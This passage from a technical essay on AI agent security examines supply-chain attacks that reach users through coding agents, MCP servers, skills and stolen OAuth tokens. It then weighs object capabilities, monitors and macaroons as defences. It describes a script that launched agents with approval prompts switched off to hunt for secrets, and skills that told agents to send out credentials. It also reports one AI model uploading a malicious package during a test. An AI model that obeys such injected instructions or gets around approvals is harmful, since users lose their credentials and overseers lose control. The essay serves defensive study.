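The script also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and told it to search the computer for files worth stealing. Some agents refused, according to the security company Wiz. The script had its own code for collecting the most valuable tokens, so a refusal limited the search but didn't prevent the theft. The case also shows that a program already running under a user's account can bypass approval prompts by starting the agent without them.

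The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories. In a second phase, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz found at least 480 affected accounts and about 6,700 exposed repositories. These figures are better evidence of harm than download counts because they measure what leaked.

Attackers have since also targeted agents' settings. On 18 May 2026, they published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code with more than 2.2 million installations. VentureBeat reports that it collected tokens for GitHub, npm and several cloud services, and specifically looked for Claude Code's settings file. The Nx team removed the malicious version within 11 minutes. Victims had to open a project during that time, so the number of installations is a very poor estimate of how many people were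 affected.

### From a package to the project's own files

Microsoft's Python package durabletask, which averaged more than 400,000 downloads a month, was the source of two attacks in 2026. In the first, someone used a stolen publishing token to upload a malicious version directly to PyPI. The upload bypassed the project's normal release process, so reviewers of its source code could not have seen the change.

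On 5 June, the attacker used the same contributor's account to change the source code on GitHub. According to StepSecurity, the new files made code run automatically when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or another code editor. The developer didn't have to install a package or ask the agent anything. Like the AGENTS.md file in Forever Security's case, these files travelled with the project, but the AGENTS.md attack relied on Codex following the file's instructions, whereas here the coding tool ran the code itself.

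GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories as a precaution within 105 seconds of starting an automated sweep. This does not mean that all 73 contained malicious files or that anyone had opened those files.

An AI model can itself be the source of a malicious package. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded one to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

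### Tool servers that were themselves hostile

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. It publishes an official MCP server on GitHub, but until September 2025 the npm package called `postmark-mcp` belonged to an unrelated developer. He had copied Postmark's code and maintained the package normally for a while, then added one line that sent a copy of every outgoing email to his server. The security company Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

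The package could send the extra copy even when the agent worked correctly. The user asked the agent to send an email, the model proposed the right call, and the host passed the right arguments to the server. If the host asked for approval, the user saw the message and recipient she intended. The server's code added the extra copy after these steps, so the approval request didn't show it.

In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman says that such servers have the same privileges as the AI assistants. That is roughly true of files on an unsandboxed computer, but the services a server can use depend on its credentials. This server needed a Postmark key from the user to do its job. A sandbox that blocked access to the user's files would not have stopped the theft, since the server needed only the key and the emails the agent passed to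 it.

BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems* reports Koi's figure of more than 1,500 downloads a week but gives no confirmed number of victims or copied emails.

Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* points out that users of the genuine server on GitHub were safe, and recommends getting servers directly from the companies that develop them. The developer's identity is the important part of this advice because anyone can publish code on GitHub, and a year later attackers were using it to distribute fake servers.

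The security company Apiiro reported two of these on 26 November 2026. They were presented as tools for traders on the Lighter and Aster cryptocurrency exchanges to check their trading volume and reward points. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server on a Windows computer, the server downloaded two malicious programs. One stole passwords and wallet data, and the other replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' addresses.

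In Apiiro's test, all this began before the agent called any tools. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) notes that an approval prompt for a later tool call would therefore have come too late. The attack relied on permission to launch the server, not on a hidden instruction to the model or a flaw in the agent.

Apiiro calculated that the attackers' 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since the first payments in February, using prices from 16 November and excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. This is the clearest financial figure for any of the malicious packages and servers here, but it does not measure losses through MCP. Apiiro counted money arriving at the addresses and published no number of victims. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the same operation had 36 live repositories,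 including trading bots and wallet tools, and only two were MCP servers. Some or even most of the money may have come through the other 34.

The projects' apparent popularity could have misled a careful user. A repository from the operation came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to come from a batch of fake accounts, and a bot had written almost all the recorded code changes. GitHub had removed 17 of the 36 repositories by the day of Apiiro's report. Scanners that check npm and PyPI couldn't find the servers, because the attackers had published nothing there.

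Agents can also lead users to such software. In tests for Island's *AgentBaiting*, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all suggested malicious repositories that nobody had shown them. The campaign behind them used roughly 7,600 repositories, some posing as MCP servers or agent skills. A model that recommends one has misjudged whom to trust, and once someone runs the program, the attack doesn't depend on any further mistake by the model.

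### Skills that changed after people installed them

A *skill* is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular kind of task. Users install skills from public registries much as they install packages. One registry, skills.sh, belongs to the hosting company Vercel.

In August 2026, the security company Zenity Labs described a campaign in which attackers copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect and send out login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

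This attack relied on the agent's authority. A skill's text cannot access the user's files on its own, so the attackers needed the model to follow their instructions, using the agent's ability to read files and run programs. Agents are supposed to follow skills, just as they are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files, so a model could refuse only by recognizing that a skill for some ordinary task had no reason to collect credentials.

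TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million installations of one family of skills. This figure doesn't support the headline, because it counts installations rather than people and includes those from before the skills became harmful. Zenity Labs couldn't say how many people had lost credentials. It also found dozens of other skills that were malicious or dangerous. Nearly a third of the dangerous skills used Claude Code or OpenClaw, another agent, to install malware.

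Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified. Copies on users' computers remained until the users deleted them.

### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

A company that runs an AI product can lose the authority its customers have given it. Salesloft, a sales-software company, makes Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Drift connects to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce, to record conversations and look up customers. Each business that set up such a connection gave Drift an OAuth token, which Drift stored so that it wouldn't have to ask for access again. These connections didn't depend on MCP, but remote MCP servers store tokens for outside services in the same way.

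*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a 2025 report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, describes how an attacker used these tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025. Salesloft explained the earlier steps in the attack in September, after Mandiant investigated.

| What the attacker did | Credential used | What allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
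| Entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Entered Drift's cloud environment and copied OAuth tokens | Not disclosed | Drift stored its customers' tokens there |
| Exported records from many businesses' Salesforce databases | The stolen tokens for Salesforce | Each business had connected Drift to its database |
| Read email in a few Google Workspace accounts on 9 August | The stolen tokens for Drift Email | The account holders had connected Drift to their email |
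| Searched the exported records for more credentials | None needed | Businesses had left keys and passwords in their records |

The attacker presented Salesforce with valid tokens belonging to Drift, an application that Salesforce customers had approved. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and the attacker couldn't reach Google Workspace accounts whose owners hadn't connected them to Drift. The customers' grants therefore limited what the attacker could steal, but the attacker could immediately use all the access that Drift might have used over years of normal operation.

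In the last step, the attacker went beyond those grants by searching the stolen customer records for credentials to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. The records included support requests, where people put passwords and keys. Cloudflare, one of the affected businesses, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all and had found no suspicious use of them. An administrator who approved Drift's access to Salesforce would not have expected to also give it access to Cloudflare's services.

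Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both can be true, since Salesforce has well over 100,000 customers. Google's figure is the best public estimate of the attack's reach, but because it counts potentially affected organizations, it doesn't establish how many lost data.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google later revoked the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Customers could do little to detect the theft before then, because the stolen tokens were on Drift's systems and the attacker's queries ran under Drift's name.

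### Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel's breach in April 2026 began with an AI tool that an employee had chosen, Context.ai's AI Office Suite. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but its settings for Google Workspace, which it used for email and documents, apparently let an employee grant these permissions without anyone else's approval.

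The attack passed through two companies before it reached Vercel's customers:

| When (2026) | What the attacker did | Credential used | What allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About February | Stole credentials from a Context.ai employee's computer | None; malware collected them | The employee had run the malware |
| March | Entered Context.ai's cloud environment and copied users' OAuth tokens | The employee's stolen credentials | The employee's access to the company's systems |
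| March | Took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | That employee's OAuth token | The "Allow All" grant and Vercel's settings |
| March to April | Entered the employee's Vercel account, then an internal environment | Not disclosed | The Workspace account gave access to the Vercel account; the rest is undisclosed |
| March to April | Listed and decrypted customers' stored settings | Access to Vercel's internal systems | Customers had stored them in a form that those systems could read |

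The dates come from the corrected version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026). The first version dated the start of the breach to June 2024 and estimated that the attacker was inside the systems for 22 months. On 21 April, after Context.ai had published its account, Trend Micro changed the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew the suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform.

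The stored settings in the last row are *environment variables*, values that Vercel supplies to a customer's program when it runs. They often include passwords and access keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back, but Trend Micro notes that this option was off by default. Vercel (2026) states that the attacker decrypted variables without that mark. Those variables were therefore encrypted in storage, contrary to one of Trend Micro's tables, but encryption offered little protection against someone inside a system that could decrypt them.

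Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October without publishing a total. It also found some compromised customer accounts that appeared to have a separate cause, so counting every account it contacted would overstate how many this incident affected. With help from GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, Vercel confirmed that the attacker had not altered any of its npm packages. This check mattered because Vercel maintains widely used packages, and altered versions could have started another attack like the one on Nx.

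Weak evidence suggests that at least one key was exposed or used before customers received a warning. One customer said OpenAI told him on 10 April that a key he kept only on Vercel had leaked, nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro treats this as a single report, not as proof that Vercel already knew of the breach.

Context.ai had discovered the intrusion in March, hired investigators and closed the affected cloud environment. Only in April did it learn from Vercel that the attacker had probably taken OAuth tokens too. Closing a vendor's servers doesn't cancel tokens already copied from them. Someone has to know the tokens were taken and revoke them at the service that issued them, in this case Google. Vercel warned that the theft could have affected hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organizations.

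In the Drift case, each business had at least decided to connect Drift to Salesforce. At Vercel, a single employee trying a tool gave Context.ai access to a work account, and that account led to systems holding other companies' secrets. Those companies had no relationship with Context.ai and no way to see that the employee had given it access.

### A stolen key that led to a false extension

On 29 October 2026, a malicious fake of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. Two weeks later, in *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor traced the attack on its users to a stolen access key it had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor.

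CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) summarizes the steps that followed:

1. The Fireworks key gave the attacker read-only access to stored *traces*, records of what Cursor's agents had read and done, mostly in 2025.
2. Some traces contained access keys that nobody had removed.
3. With those keys, the attacker entered other Cursor systems and stole more data.
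4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker put the false extension in the marketplace.

The first key could only read, but the contents of the traces gave the attacker enough additional authority to publish software to Cursor's users. Nobody could have seen this risk from a table of the key's permissions. When an agent opens a settings file or prints an error message, it may bring a password into its context, and a company that keeps the trace also keeps the password. This is a practical reason for the MCP rule that an outside service's tokens must never pass through the client.

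According to CyberSec24, Cursor found that the attacker had accessed traces from fewer than 0.05% of its users and compromised access keys belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The traces came from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode. The attack also affected other Fireworks customers. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of note and document software.

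According to a Cursor statement quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the attacker placed a false copy of Anthropic's extension directly on the cache that Cursor's marketplace used to deliver files. Anthropic's own extension was unaffected, so a user who checked the publisher's name and reputation would have found nothing wrong. The false copy was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

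The extension tried to set up permanent remote access to each computer. Cursor's *Security notice* says that this failed on most Windows and Mac computers because the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on remote login. The extension still sent the attacker information about the computer and added the attacker's login key. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline but did not publish how many computers the attacker entered. At most 5,000 people received the extension, and far fewer may have suffered serious harm.

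A similar sequence of events had occurred that month with LiteLLM, software that gives programs access to many companies' models through one connection. Attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens, then published a malicious package on PyPI, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

### Which attacks needed a deceived model?

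| Case | What did the damage | Did a model have to follow a hostile instruction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nx, August 2025 | Installation script | No, except for part of the file search |
| `postmark-mcp` | The server's own code | No |
| durabletask | Package code, and project files that ran on opening | No |
| Cloned skills | An agent that followed the skill | Yes |
| Fake cryptocurrency servers | Code that ran when the server started | No |
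| Salesloft Drift | An attacker with stolen tokens | No |
| Context.ai and Vercel | An attacker with stolen tokens and accounts | No |
| False Claude Code extension | Stolen credentials, then the extension's code | No |

A model that never obeyed an injected instruction would have prevented only the skills campaign and part of the search in the Nx attack. A monitor that checks each call the model proposes would have had largely the same limits. It could stop an agent from following a skill's instruction to send credentials to an unknown address, but it would have approved the emails that `postmark-mcp` copied, since those calls were exactly what the user wanted.

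Protecting against hostile code requires limits on the program itself. A sandbox set up before installation or launch could have kept the Nx script or the fake cryptocurrency servers away from the user's passwords. Containing `postmark-mcp` would have required restricting the Postmark key or the addresses that could receive mail.

Neither a sandbox on the user's computer nor a monitor around her agent can stop someone who has a copy of her token. The attackers in the Drift and Vercel cases called the outside services directly, so the damage depended on what each token permitted and how long it stayed valid. The developer faces the same risk if the operator of her remote repository server stores a token for her code. She can reduce that risk by limiting the token to one repository and revoking it at the code host when she stops using the server.

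## Do object capabilities, where holding a reference is the permission, help?

A token limited to one repository grants less access than a token for a whole account. Object-capability systems apply the same principle to everything a program uses. A program starts without access to files, accounts or the network. It can act on something only if someone has given it a *reference* to it, and holding that reference is all the permission it needs.

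### Where a program's references come from

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn gave every computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it as code. A program used an entry by giving its position in the list, such as 3, and got whatever the operating system had put there. It had no way to refer to an object that wasn't on the list. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first designs, says the paper introduced the word "capability" and described a hypothetical operating system. Engineers later built working ones, including KeyKOS from Tymshare, the company whose compiler had overwritten its billing records.

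Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis, applies the discipline to programming languages, where objects already use references to call each other. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects in a running program. If Bob doesn't start out with a reference to Carol, he can get one in only three ways:

- *Creation.* Bob creates Carol and so holds the first reference to her.
- *Endowment.* Alice, who has a reference to Carol, creates Bob and gives him that reference as part of his initial state.
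- *Introduction.* Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing the one to Carol.

Guessing a file name or password doesn't help Bob, because these are only data and he can't turn data into a reference. The language must prevent code from converting numbers into pointers, reading another object's private variables or leaving messages in shared global variables. Miller explains that Java doesn't meet this standard, because any code can reach certain built-in classes by name, and some of them carry authority.

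Under these rules, Tymshare's staff would have given Hardy's compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user would have given it a reference to the output file. The user had no reference to the billing file, so they couldn't have passed one on. If the user had typed that file's name, the compiler would have received only text, which carries no permission to write to the file.

A program that holds references from several parties can still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on a ring until a door opens. To avoid this mistake, the program must keep track of why it received each reference and use it only for that purpose.

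### Confinement and revocation

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues correct three misconceptions about capabilities. One is that capabilities and access lists are equivalent because both record the same access matrix, capabilities by subject and access lists by object. They argue that the matrix shows permissions only at one moment, and that the two kinds of system change it by different rules. With access lists, programs also name an object separately from the right to use it, which is how the compiler went wrong.

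Contrary to another belief, a system can stop capabilities from spreading. Boebert argued in 1984 that a program with low security clearance could write one of its capabilities into memory that a high-clearance program can read, and the high-clearance program could then use it to pass secrets down. This works only if programs can copy capabilities like ordinary data, which KeyKOS and most other capability systems prevent. Shapiro and Weber formally verified in 2000 that such systems can confine information. But an OAuth bearer token is just a string, so Boebert's objection still applies to it.

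The third belief was that nobody can withdraw a capability after handing it over. A short piece of code, shown below, gets around this.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist, objected on a mailing list in 2015 that Miller and colleagues had picked their examples carefully and offered theoretical solutions that might not work in practice. His criticism is unconvincing on confinement, because KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, had already achieved it. It is more convincing on the claim that capabilities help programmers avoid confused deputies, which the paper supports with argument and examples but no measurements.

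### Three ways to limit a reference

The following pseudocode assumes a language in which outside code can't see the variables inside a function. A *narrowing wrapper* offers only some of an object's operations:

```
function reader(repository):
    function read(file):
        return repository.read(file)
    return read
```

The developer's host could call `reader` and give the assistant the result. The assistant could then read files but not edit them, because it would have no reference to `repository` itself.

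A *revocable forwarder*, which Redell described in 1974, passes requests on until its creator switches it off:

```
function revocable(target):
    active = true
    function forward(request):
        if not active: refuse
        return target(request)
    function revoke():
        active = false
    return forward, revoke
```

The host gives the assistant `forward` and keeps `revoke`. If the assistant passes `forward` to another agent, one call to `revoke` cuts off both agents. Miller points out that a table of permissions would show no change, because the assistant still has permission to call `forward`. Only someone who knows how the code behaves can see that the assistant's authority is gone.

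The forwarder has a weakness. Suppose the assistant asks the repository for a branch and gets back a direct reference to it. That reference would still work after the host called `revoke`. A *membrane* prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction:

```
function membrane(target):
    active = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        function forward(arguments):
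            if not active: refuse
            return wrap(x(wrap each argument))
        return forward
    function revoke():
        active = false
    return wrap(target), revoke
```

A membrane passes plain data through unchanged, so revoking the membrane stops further access to the repository but can't take back code the assistant has already read.

### The coding assistant, rebuilt

Suppose a program with no language model in it prepares the developer's weekly task. It gives the assistant one reference that returns the week's issues, one that reads the private code, and, for each issue, one that can post a single reply to it. The assistant has no other tools, and the program revokes all the references when the task ends.

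A stranger's issue can no longer lead the assistant to edit the private code or comment elsewhere on the tracker. It can still lead the assistant to copy private code into a reply, because the assistant needs references for both reading the code and posting the reply to do its job.

The developer could narrow that path by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads an issue and fills in a form with fixed choices, such as which library function fails and how. The second gets the form and the reference to the private code, but no way to post. It answers "affected", "not affected" or "unclear", and the program posts the matching prewritten reply.

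| What the stranger could cause | Original set-up | One assistant with narrow references | Two agents with fixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits to the private code | Yes | No | No |
| Comments in the developer's name | Any public comment the server allows | One reply to each of the week's issues | One prewritten reply to each issue |
| Disclosure of the private code | Any part | Any part that fits in the replies | One of three answers for each issue |
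| Calls after the task ends | Yes, if the assistant keeps running | No | No |

An answer chosen from three options can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Twenty issues could therefore reveal at most about 32 bits, although a stranger could open more issues later. The agent also becomes less useful to the developer, because it can no longer explain to anyone what is wrong or how to fix it.

None of this restrains an operator who misuses a token stored on the remote repository server.

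Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) prove in *DelegateGuard* that narrowing references alone can't close the path through the replies. Their proof covers any monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which kind of data and where the data will go, but ignores the content and the amount. If such a monitor allows a harmless public comment, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret but matches the harmless one in all those respects.

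Their experiments showed the same limit. They built a monitor that gives each agent a list of permitted purposes, kinds of data, operations and destinations, and tested it on five office tasks. In conversations run by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, injected text caused leaks in 38 of 45 cases without the monitor and 9 of 45 with it. All nine leaks were in code review, where the permitted destination was a public comment. The monitor didn't prevent any of the 45 harmless runs from finishing.

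Capabilities added less than the drop from 38 to 9 suggests. In a separate test with scripted agents, DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations each leaked in 20% of cases. DelegateGuard also stopped all ten other cases, in which an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to a permitted place, while the plain list stopped none of them. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret prevented every leak in the scripted test, but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish.

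### Why language models are an awkward fit

A language model can't hold a reference, because it produces only text. The host has to keep the references and give the model labels for them, much as programs in Dennis and Van Horn's design referred to capabilities by their positions in a list. Injected text can't add to the host's references, but it can influence which one the model chooses and how the model uses it.

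Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities as a remedy for the authority that a host gathers from all its servers. But its claim that an object-capability system has "no confused deputies" is too strong when a model holds the references. The developer's rebuilt assistant holds only the references it needs, yet a stranger can still trick it into using one of them for the wrong purpose.

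Another proposal limits an agent to the authority shared by everyone in its chain of delegation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this limit rules out confused deputies by design. The limit would help if a less privileged colleague asked the assistant for the code, but not against the stranger, who isn't in the chain. The developer delegates the task to the assistant, and the authority they share includes both reading the code and posting comments.

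Most existing web services don't accept references of this kind. The code host receives a token, identifies the account behind it and looks up what that account may do. A wrapper that narrows access on the developer's computer therefore still relies on a broader token, and anyone who steals that token can bypass the wrapper. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that when a permission covers several resources, the caller has to name the resource separately, which brings back the confused deputy problem. They recommend first deriving a permission for the single resource and using that.

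Someone must also decide which capabilities to grant. *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes an operating system without ambient authority. Each application still listed the capabilities it needed in a manifest, and a "capability oracle" decided whether to provide them. The object-capability rules applied only after that decision.

Deciding how much authority to grant is harder with agents. Bucci and colleagues observe that conventional software sets out in advance how it will do a task, while an agent works this out as it goes, so the least authority it needs changes along the way. If the user grants too little, the agent keeps asking for more, and the user may eventually approve everything. A single mistaken grant can let many attacks through. With the correct grants, DelegateGuard's monitor stopped all 45 prepared attacks. After Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external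 destination for convenience, 30 of the attacks succeeded, although the monitor was working exactly as before.

### A fresh agent for each task

One way to keep unrelated authority out of a model's reach is to start a new agent for every task. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes such a design from Cloudflare. A person writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the agent gets only the access that the template, the data owners' policies and the authority of the person who started the task all allow. It can't gain more during the task, even if a person approves.

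However, a mechanism called the *Trust Ratchet* removes permissions when the agent is about to receive sensitive data. The host withholds the data until every part of the system has confirmed the new restrictions, and the permissions return only in a new task.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. At first, the agent also has permission to contact the processor's support desk. The report counts as protected, so the host removes that permission before the model sees the report. One ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The model tries to do so, and the host blocks the attempt.

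The agent can't hide the account history in its summary either. Trusted code checks that the result contains only a status and totals, stores it, and returns an identifier. The posting tool accepts only this identifier, so the model can't substitute its own text. The identifier works much like a reference to one approved message. But the design as a whole isn't an object-capability system, because it checks the agent's identity and task at every action.

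Applied strictly, the Trust Ratchet would stop the coding assistant from posting public comments as soon as it read private code, and the developer would again have to settle for fixed replies. Starting a fresh agent also doesn't help when several people share an agent. If one colleague may see revenue figures and another may not, the agent could reveal them when answering the second. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution to this problem.

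### Packages under the same rules

Object capabilities work better for the code in a tool server, because that code can hold real references. Miller's thesis describes a *loader* that starts code with only the references the caller supplies, so the caller can run code it doesn't trust. In an ordinary JavaScript server, by contrast, any package can import the standard modules for files and the network.

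HardenedJS is a restricted form of JavaScript that closes this gap. It freezes the language's built-in objects so one package can't change them for the others, and it runs code in *compartments* that contain only what their creator puts there. Endo, a set of tools based on HardenedJS, can load each package into its own compartment. In the event-stream case, a package for processing streams of data needed neither the network nor the wallet's keys, so a compartment that provided only the data could have kept it away from both.

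This wouldn't have stopped every hostile package described earlier. The malicious Nx script ran during installation, before any compartment could exist. A compartment that let `postmark-mcp` send email would also have let it send the extra copies. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities each of a server's dozens of dependencies should receive.

Another approach is to have each server declare the permissions it needs, then enforce them from outside the server. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, report that their system for MCP servers blocked most of the threats in several malicious servers and added negligible delay. The system doesn't use object capabilities, but the argument for Endo still needs a test like this against hostile tool servers.

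### Why an MCP handle doesn't prove who is calling

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a state handle, such as the identifier for a shopping basket, as authentication, even though such handles look like capabilities. An attacker might obtain or guess someone else's handle, so servers should make handles hard to guess and also check who owns them.

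The July 2026 release made this more pressing. The old session number travelled in a message header, while a handle is part of the conversation. The security company Backslash Security notes that the model can now see the handle, and that anyone who obtains it may be able to use it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models can keep any secret when given a sufficiently clever prompt.

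A capability designer could agree with all of this and still object to the conclusion, because the problem comes from putting the handle in the model's context as a string, where it can spread like any other data. The host could instead keep the real reference and show the model a label such as "basket 2". The label would work only through the host's list, so a stranger who learned it would gain no access.

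Checking who owns a handle also doesn't help if injected text leads the developer's own assistant to use one of hers. If each task came with its own references, the assistant could reach only the baskets it needed for that task.

The check also prevents the developer from letting a colleague use one basket by passing on its handle. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who can't delegate a permission often share their login credentials or relay the other person's requests. Sharing credentials usually gives away more than the one permission, and both workarounds hide who was responsible.

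A server can require both the right user and the right reference. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) lists "principal binding" and "scoped capability invocation" as separate requirements for software that runs agents. But MCP's rule is the safer default as long as handles pass through the model's context.

### What exists and what remains a proposal

| Design | Status | Evidence |
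| --- | --- | --- |
| KeyKOS and EROS | Working operating systems | Practical use, and a formal proof of confinement for EROS |
| HardenedJS and Endo | Working software | Isolates packages, with no known attack rates for tool servers |
| DelegateGuard | Research prototype | Tests on five kinds of office task |
| Agent Access Model | Design, partly based on existing standards | A worked example, but no measurements |
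| Semgrep's scheme for agents to request narrow permissions | Proposal for A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate | None yet |

*AGENTCAP* also reports test results, but for signed tokens that a gateway checks, which raise different questions from object references.

A more useful experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks in three setups: its usual tools, a plain list of permitted actions, and references made for each task, and count the successful attacks and unfinished tasks in each. DelegateGuard comes closest, but its injection tests used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and its researchers wrote the grants. Ordinary developers would have to write their own grants, and nobody seems to have measured how often they would allow too much.

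## Do credentials that can only be narrowed help?

A thief can bypass a narrowing wrapper by stealing the broad token behind it, so narrowing the token itself would be safer. With an ordinary OAuth token, only the authorization server can do that. Other kinds of credential let any holder make a narrower version and pass it on. The receiver can narrow it further but can't widen it. Security researchers call this narrowing *attenuation*.

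### How a macaroon works

The best-known credential of this kind is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014). It consists of an identifier, followed by a list of restrictions such as "operation = read", and one signature. The service refuses any request that breaks a restriction.

The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but someone who sees only the message and its code can't work out the key or the code for a different message.

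Suppose the developer's code host issued macaroons. It keeps a root key *K* secret and uses it to sign a fresh identifier. The program that prepares her weekly task then adds two restrictions before it starts the assistant, each time using the previous signature as the key:

| Macaroon | Messages | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full access | Identifier | *s*₁ = HMAC(*K*, identifier) |
| One repository | Identifier; "repository = payments" | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "repository = payments") |
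| One repository, read-only | Identifier; "repository = payments"; "operation = read" | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "operation = read") |

A macaroon contains only its last signature, so the assistant gets *s*₃ but not *s*₁ or *s*₂. When the assistant sends a request, the code host recomputes all three signatures, starting from *K*, and compares the last one with the one it received. It then checks the request against both restrictions.

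If injected text leads the assistant to try to edit the code, the assistant will need a macaroon without "operation = read". That macaroon requires *s*₂, which was the key for computing *s*₃, and nobody can recover an HMAC key from the output. The assistant can't drop the repository restriction either, because the new signature would be HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read") and it doesn't have *s*₁. It can add a restriction, such as an expiry time, because that requires only the key *s*₃. Adding "operation = write" wouldn't let it edit the code, since every restriction must hold and no request is both a read and a write.

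Narrowing a macaroon restricts only those who receive it afterward. The program that prepared the task still has the original macaroon, with full access, so it must not take instructions from text that a stranger could have written. An agent that narrows a broad macaroon for a helper can also still misuse the broad one.

A restriction can also require outside evidence, such as another service's recent confirmation that nobody has revoked the access. The holder must fetch this evidence and send it with the request. A simpler precaution is to make macaroons expire within seconds or minutes. This is practical because anyone with a longer-lived macaroon can make short-lived ones from it without contacting the code host.

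Macaroons have two drawbacks for agents. Like most OAuth tokens, they are bearer credentials, so a thief can use a copied macaroon for anything its restrictions allow. Also, a service needs *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can issue new ones without restrictions. If the code host shared *K* with ten tool servers so that they could check macaroons, each operator could issue a macaroon that gives full access to the developer's code. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft proposal, gives this risk as a reason to use a different kind of signature.

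### Token exchange and the IETF draft

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way to trade one OAuth token for another. A server that has received a user's token sends it to the authorization server and gets back a token for a second service. The developer's remote repository server could use this to reach her code host, since it is not allowed to forward the token she sent.

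The authorization server can make the new token narrower, but the standard doesn't require it to. In a draft of the standard, Jones writes only that the new token "might be" more narrowly scoped, and leaves the tokens' security properties out of scope. A token can record who is acting for whom, but as Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents*, this record doesn't reduce anyone's authority. To narrow each token, the authorization server has to take part every time one agent hands work to another.

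*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes OAuth tokens that holders can narrow on their own. A token lists the tools an agent may call and the argument values it may pass, and contains the agent's public key. To delegate, the agent writes a child token containing the receiver's public key and signs it with its own private key.

When an agent calls a tool, it presents the whole chain of tokens to a gateway in front of the tool. Let C(*T*) be all the combinations of tool and arguments that token *T* permits. For each parent and child in the chain, the gateway checks that

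C(child) ⊆ C(parent),

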